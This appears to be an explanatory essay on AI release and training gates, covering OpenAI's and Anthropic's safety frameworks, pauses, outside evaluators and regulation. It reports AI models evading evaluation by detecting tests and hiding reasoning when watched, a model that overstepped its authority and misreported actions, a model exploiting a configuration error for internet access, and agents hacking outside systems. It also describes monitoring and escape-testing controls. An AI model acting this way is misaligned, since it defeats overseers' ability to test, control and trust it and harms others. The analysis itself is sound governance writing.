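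A safety test can also miss the loss of a backup safeguard. Suppose the office agent's prompt forbids it to delete records without permission, but the current model would ask first even without that instruction. Removing the instruction changes no test result, so an edit that cuts it to shorten the prompt can pass. The loss matters only later, for example when the team switches to a model that needs the instruction. *Masked Erosion* warns that such deletions can pass even a check that the edited safeguard still behaves like the original. One of the gates the paper examines restores the safety text after every edit, so the agent can't remove it.

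Rare harms are the hardest to include in these loops. With 200 validation tasks, an agent at the office team's limit of 5 severe violations per 10,000 would cause 0.1 violations on average, so the gate would usually find none. To keep the chance of accepting any unsafe edit over 30 rounds to at most 5%, the team would need about 12,800 new tasks without a violation for each edit, or 384,000 in all. The team could instead let the agent edit itself in a closed environment and test only the final version for safety, which takes at least 6,000 new tasks. But if that version fails, the team has to find out which of the accepted edits caused the harm or go back to the original version.

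## Do AI laboratories keep to their safety gates when delay is costly?

If the office team finds a problem late, it can return to the original version and lose a few weeks of work. A company that trains the most advanced models has more to lose, because it has already paid for the training and customers may switch to a rival while they wait. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

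OpenAI and Anthropic have both held models back to their own disadvantage. They have also loosened some of their written rules, and they mostly decide for themselves whether a model meets the rules.

### How the cost of delay can shift a decision

Kaur's rule, which weighs the harm of a false approval against that of a false rejection, can be rewritten as a limit on risk. If an unsafe release does harm H and an unnecessary delay costs D, the highest acceptable probability that the model is unsafe is

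D / (H + D)

If H is 100 and D is 5, the company should release the model if this probability is at most 4.8%. If a rival launches a strong product and D rises to 20, the limit rises to 16.7%, although nobody has learned anything new about the model.

The company may also bear only part of the harm. If nine-tenths of H falls on other people and the company ignores that share, it will accept a probability of 33% even when D is 5. A threshold fixed in advance prevents both shifts as long as the company keeps to it, but if the rule only requires the risk to be low enough, reviewers under pressure can accept more risk without breaking it.

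### OpenAI's release rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. The review works as follows:

1. Automated tests measure these capabilities in a version of the model that almost never refuses. OpenAI decides beforehand which scores suggest that the model has crossed a threshold.
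2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reads the results and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or needs more study.
3. If it has, staff write a second report on the safeguards, and the group judges whether these "sufficiently minimize" the risk.
4. The group makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership takes the final decision and can reject the recommendation, while a committee of the board oversees the process.

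A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. It reaches the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human help.

| Question | Fixed requirement | Left to judgement |
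|---|---|---|
| Has the model crossed a threshold? | Tests with scores chosen in advance | The advisory group considers all the evidence, not only the scores |
| May OpenAI release a High model? | Only if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | How small the remaining risk must be |
| May OpenAI keep developing a Critical model? | Only once it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | What that standard is |
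| May OpenAI relax its safeguards after a competitor's release? | Only under three conditions | Whether this would "meaningfully" increase the overall risk |

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the High level is formally a hard gate: a model without adequate safeguards may not ship. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from ailabwatch, argues that a promise to minimise risk sufficiently has almost no content, because the same standard would be right for any dangerous capability.

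OpenAI's staff must choose how to measure each safeguard and set a threshold for how well it has to work, but they do this while planning a particular release, when they already know which model the threshold might block. A numerical limit on the final risk would be hard to test. By the rule of three, showing that a disaster happens in fewer than one in a million conversations would take 3 million independent trials without a disaster.

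Some smaller changes don't need a full review. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safeguards for distilled, fine-tuned or quantised versions of a model below the High level, unless it has reason to think they are much more capable. This rule is reasonable for dangerous knowledge, which compression rarely adds, but it would not catch the loss of refusals that Kadadekar found in quantised models. A team concerned about less extreme harms would need a separate gate for refusals.

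In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It applies to much smaller disasters, with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, but it again uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. According to the framework, when OpenAI could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it treated the model as if it had. Like a non-inferiority test, this practice puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe.

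OpenAI (2026) wrote when it published the second document that the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting that framework because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds.

### What a competitor's release changes

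The High threshold for biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so newer rival models don't make it more lenient. The safeguards are a different matter. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. Its reason is that such a release could increase the danger to the world and limit how much OpenAI's safeguards can reduce it. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

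- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI announces the change publicly.
- OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this claim.

Suppose the office team adopts the same clause, and a competitor releases an agent with 12 severe violations per 10,000 tasks. The team's limit could rise from 5 to just under 12, and candidate A, with 10, would pass. The first condition should prevent this, because A's accidents would add to the competitor's. That condition is easier to meet for misuse than for accidents.

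The third condition limits upward drift between competitors, since two companies that both use OpenAI's clause can't each exceed the other. But one careless company without the clause can still raise everyone else's limit to just below its own rate.

80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* sums up the clause as a rule that OpenAI might have to cut corners if someone else does. This summary correctly identifies the incentive but leaves out the three conditions. Competitors can also influence the decision less visibly, because the advisory group considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not apply the three conditions to this routine step.

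Anthropic also loosened its rule. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that the company originally pledged not to release models above certain capability levels until it had sufficiently robust safety measures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause development over inadequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

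The old rule called for stopping whenever safeguards were inadequate. The new rule adds a second condition, a significant lead. If the leading companies are usually only a few months apart, as Amodei believes, that condition may seldom be met.

In June Anthropic defended the reasoning behind such conditions. According to Fudan University's summary, Anthropic argued that a laboratory that stops alone will fall behind its competitors without achieving its wider safety goals. A useful pause would therefore need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop together, with a way to check that they had.

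In 2022 Anthropic finished its first Claude model and kept it back for more safety testing. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had hoped to avoid began anyway. TIME reports that the decision to wait probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei still suspected that the decision was right, but said it was "not totally clear-cut."

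*What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* replies that Anthropic's argument ignores many other effects of a lone pause. Anthropic's own strategy relies on some such effects. The company hopes to start a "race to the top" in which competitors copy its safety measures, and OpenAI did match its pledge in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators. If one company's example can change what others do, a lone pause might achieve more than the June argument allows. But OpenAI's response does not show that rivals would join a pause, because copying an inspection scheme is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work.

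Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the simpler objection that a lab never has to keep a promise to slow down only if every rival does the same, because at least one rival will refuse.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

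Eleven days later OpenAI announced a wider slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the new evidence about Astra and the July attack on Hugging Face.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter security caused significant costs and delays to research, and that new monitoring increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by an estimated 20%. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, told reporters that work would stay stopped for "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

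If a monitoring alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even without proof that the model is dangerous.

It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its Critical rule. Read strictly, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI continued smaller-scale training during the August pause, partly to test its safeguards. It could argue that it had not yet classified Astra as Critical, or that its new requirements were the safeguards the rule requires. Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI writes the standard and decides when a model meets it. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it was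 still rewriting the framework when Astra came close.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, and OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. According to 80,000 Hours, testers found that about half the time Astra could tell it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. They told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe. This account is critical of OpenAI, which had other evidence and safeguards to consider. But holding back the model would have matched the caution OpenAI applies to inconclusive tests of dangerous capabilities.

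### GPT-6.1 Astra and the stages of review

Later that month, OpenAI made the opposite decision about the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and held it back. OpenAI has since said that it needed more time to meet its safety standards. As far as is known, the standard it missed concerned alignment rather than a dangerous capability, because the model overstepped its authority and misreported some of its actions. OpenAI has not published a threshold, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether a written rule required the decision.

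This is still good evidence that OpenAI will give up a planned release for safety reasons. The delay may have been easier to accept because OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra and already had a leading model to sell. It is harder to know what the company would have done if the problem had appeared in GPT-6 Astra while a rival was ahead.

OpenAI stopped training again in September. It halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports this from OpenAI's post of 18 November. The article also reports that OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

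The same post explains that a model needs a new safety review at each of the three stages because OpenAI relies on different protections at each. During training, OpenAI knows least about how the model will behave, so it cuts the computers off from the live internet and monitors the model closely. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape, to test the barriers. Employees later give a model access to the company's code and messages, which makes the model's own restraint more important.

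For the office agent, this would mean separate approvals for tests on invented records, work on the team's own calendars and work with customers' data. A model that fails at the second stage can still do useful work at the first, so a rejection is less disruptive than it would be if one approval covered all three.

OpenAI leaves the advisory group's role in these reviews open, writing that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board's committee. It also asks for safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use. The company must write down its reasons in a safety case, but someone still has to judge whether they are good enough.

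### What Anthropic paused

Anthropic has a longer record of short delays. In February 2025, shortly before the planned launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its safety staff warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. The company was closing an investment round at a valuation above $61 billion, and its rivals were preparing their own models. Amodei ordered more tests, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report. After almost a week, the tests showed that the model was less capable than feared, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to deliberately weaken a model or postpone its launch if the required safeguards were not ready.

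In summer 2026 Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own models had broken into outside systems, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. In August the company had no plans to release a stronger system, which it called Model 2, but its staff used it heavily for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A gate on public release alone would not have limited what this model could do inside the company.

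On 30 November Amodei published an essay that announced or described three separate measures:

| Measure | What stops | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | When Anthropic is better at detecting misuse |
| Training delay | Pretraining, the first stage of training, for the next model | January at the earliest, after a delay of at least six weeks |
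| Waiting period | Use of a newly trained frontier model in research on making later models more capable | 14 days after its training |

News reports often merged the pause in release with the delay in training. Nolan (2026) is titled *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, but the article mainly describes the delay in training. A model whose pretraining hasn't started is months away from any release decision, so this delay is not a release gate. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the two.

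Anthropic's reasons for delaying training and pausing releases also differ. It delayed training to protect the new model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted this. He has promised to extend the delay if the company is not satisfied by January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the release pause depends instead on better detection of misuse. The exact scope of that pause is uncertain, since Scripps News describes a pause on new advanced models, while Tech Trenches writes that it covers some newer models. Anthropic had released updated versions of its leading models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

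Anthropic is accepting a delay and reassigning staff. Nolan reports that the company has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely, and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic's delay appears to go further than its February policy would require of a company without a significant lead.

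Anthropic's share price does not show what investors thought of the delay. The shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the news, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But Tech Trenches points out that they were joining major stock indexes at the close, which forced some funds to buy them.

### What outsiders can check

Customers can see whether a company has released a model, but not when it would have started training the next one. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic is the only source for both the original November date and the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is finished.

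There is some indirect evidence for the delay. Anthropic told investors in its October share-sale prospectus that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month to protect its weights. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so even this critic believes that something was postponed. The 14-day waiting period is harder to verify because safety research is exempt and Anthropic would have to classify each project. An evaluator could check these decisions, but the critic found no promise that anyone will do so or publish a record.

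Both companies have begun to give outsiders access. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Amodei's September plan to give evaluators access like that of employees. They would check whether a company follows its stated practices, report incidents and help assess how models are trained. A release gate needs this work, but the plan does not describe any power for the evaluators to block a release.

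In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four can see some unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests.

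The terms for Apollo Research show how much the public may learn from these agreements. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. They may publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, though they can disclose any refusal to confirm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they provide less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

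METR also spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. OpenAI's framework would call a model Critical if it helped make progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. The two measures differ, but METR's estimate suggests that outsiders can collect evidence relevant to such a threshold. METR could not share all of its evidence, and according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

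Companies' published frameworks may also differ from the rules they use. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi observes that Anthropic has one framework for California's law and another "for real". OpenAI also has two, and explains that its Preparedness Framework can go beyond legal requirements. That is a sensible reason to keep both, but a regulator who checks only the legal document may miss the rule that decides a release.

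### Who could force a company to stop

The strongest remedy would be a gate that the company doesn't control. In June 2026 Amodei proposed one modelled on aviation safety. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) explains that models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would need outside tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that failed, but to prevent political abuse, it could not use this power for anything else.

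In his November essay he goes further. He wants tests by government agencies or licensed organisations, risk assessments that cover models used inside companies, and a block on training or releasing models that become more capable without matching improvements in safety. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Anthropic had presented a weaker draft bill to members of Congress in October, according to Tech Trenches. Only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would have left a model on sale unless the government could prove the danger, whereas a requirement for matching safety improvements would keep it off the market until the developer had made them. As with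 inferiority and non-inferiority tests, who bears the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but an Anthropic official later said the company would revise that part.

Some critics think such a gate would be too powerful. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also expects large companies to shape rules that smaller ones can't afford to follow. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues nearly the opposite, that leading companies already test their models, so a law requiring tests will change little unless a bad result has consequences.

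The main national commitment in the United States is a voluntary accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump in September. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. In November the state also sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court would have to decide whether that is true, and lawsuits usually come after the harm has happened.

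The European Union can do more, because since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses. Companies don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, and a restriction would apply only within the EU.
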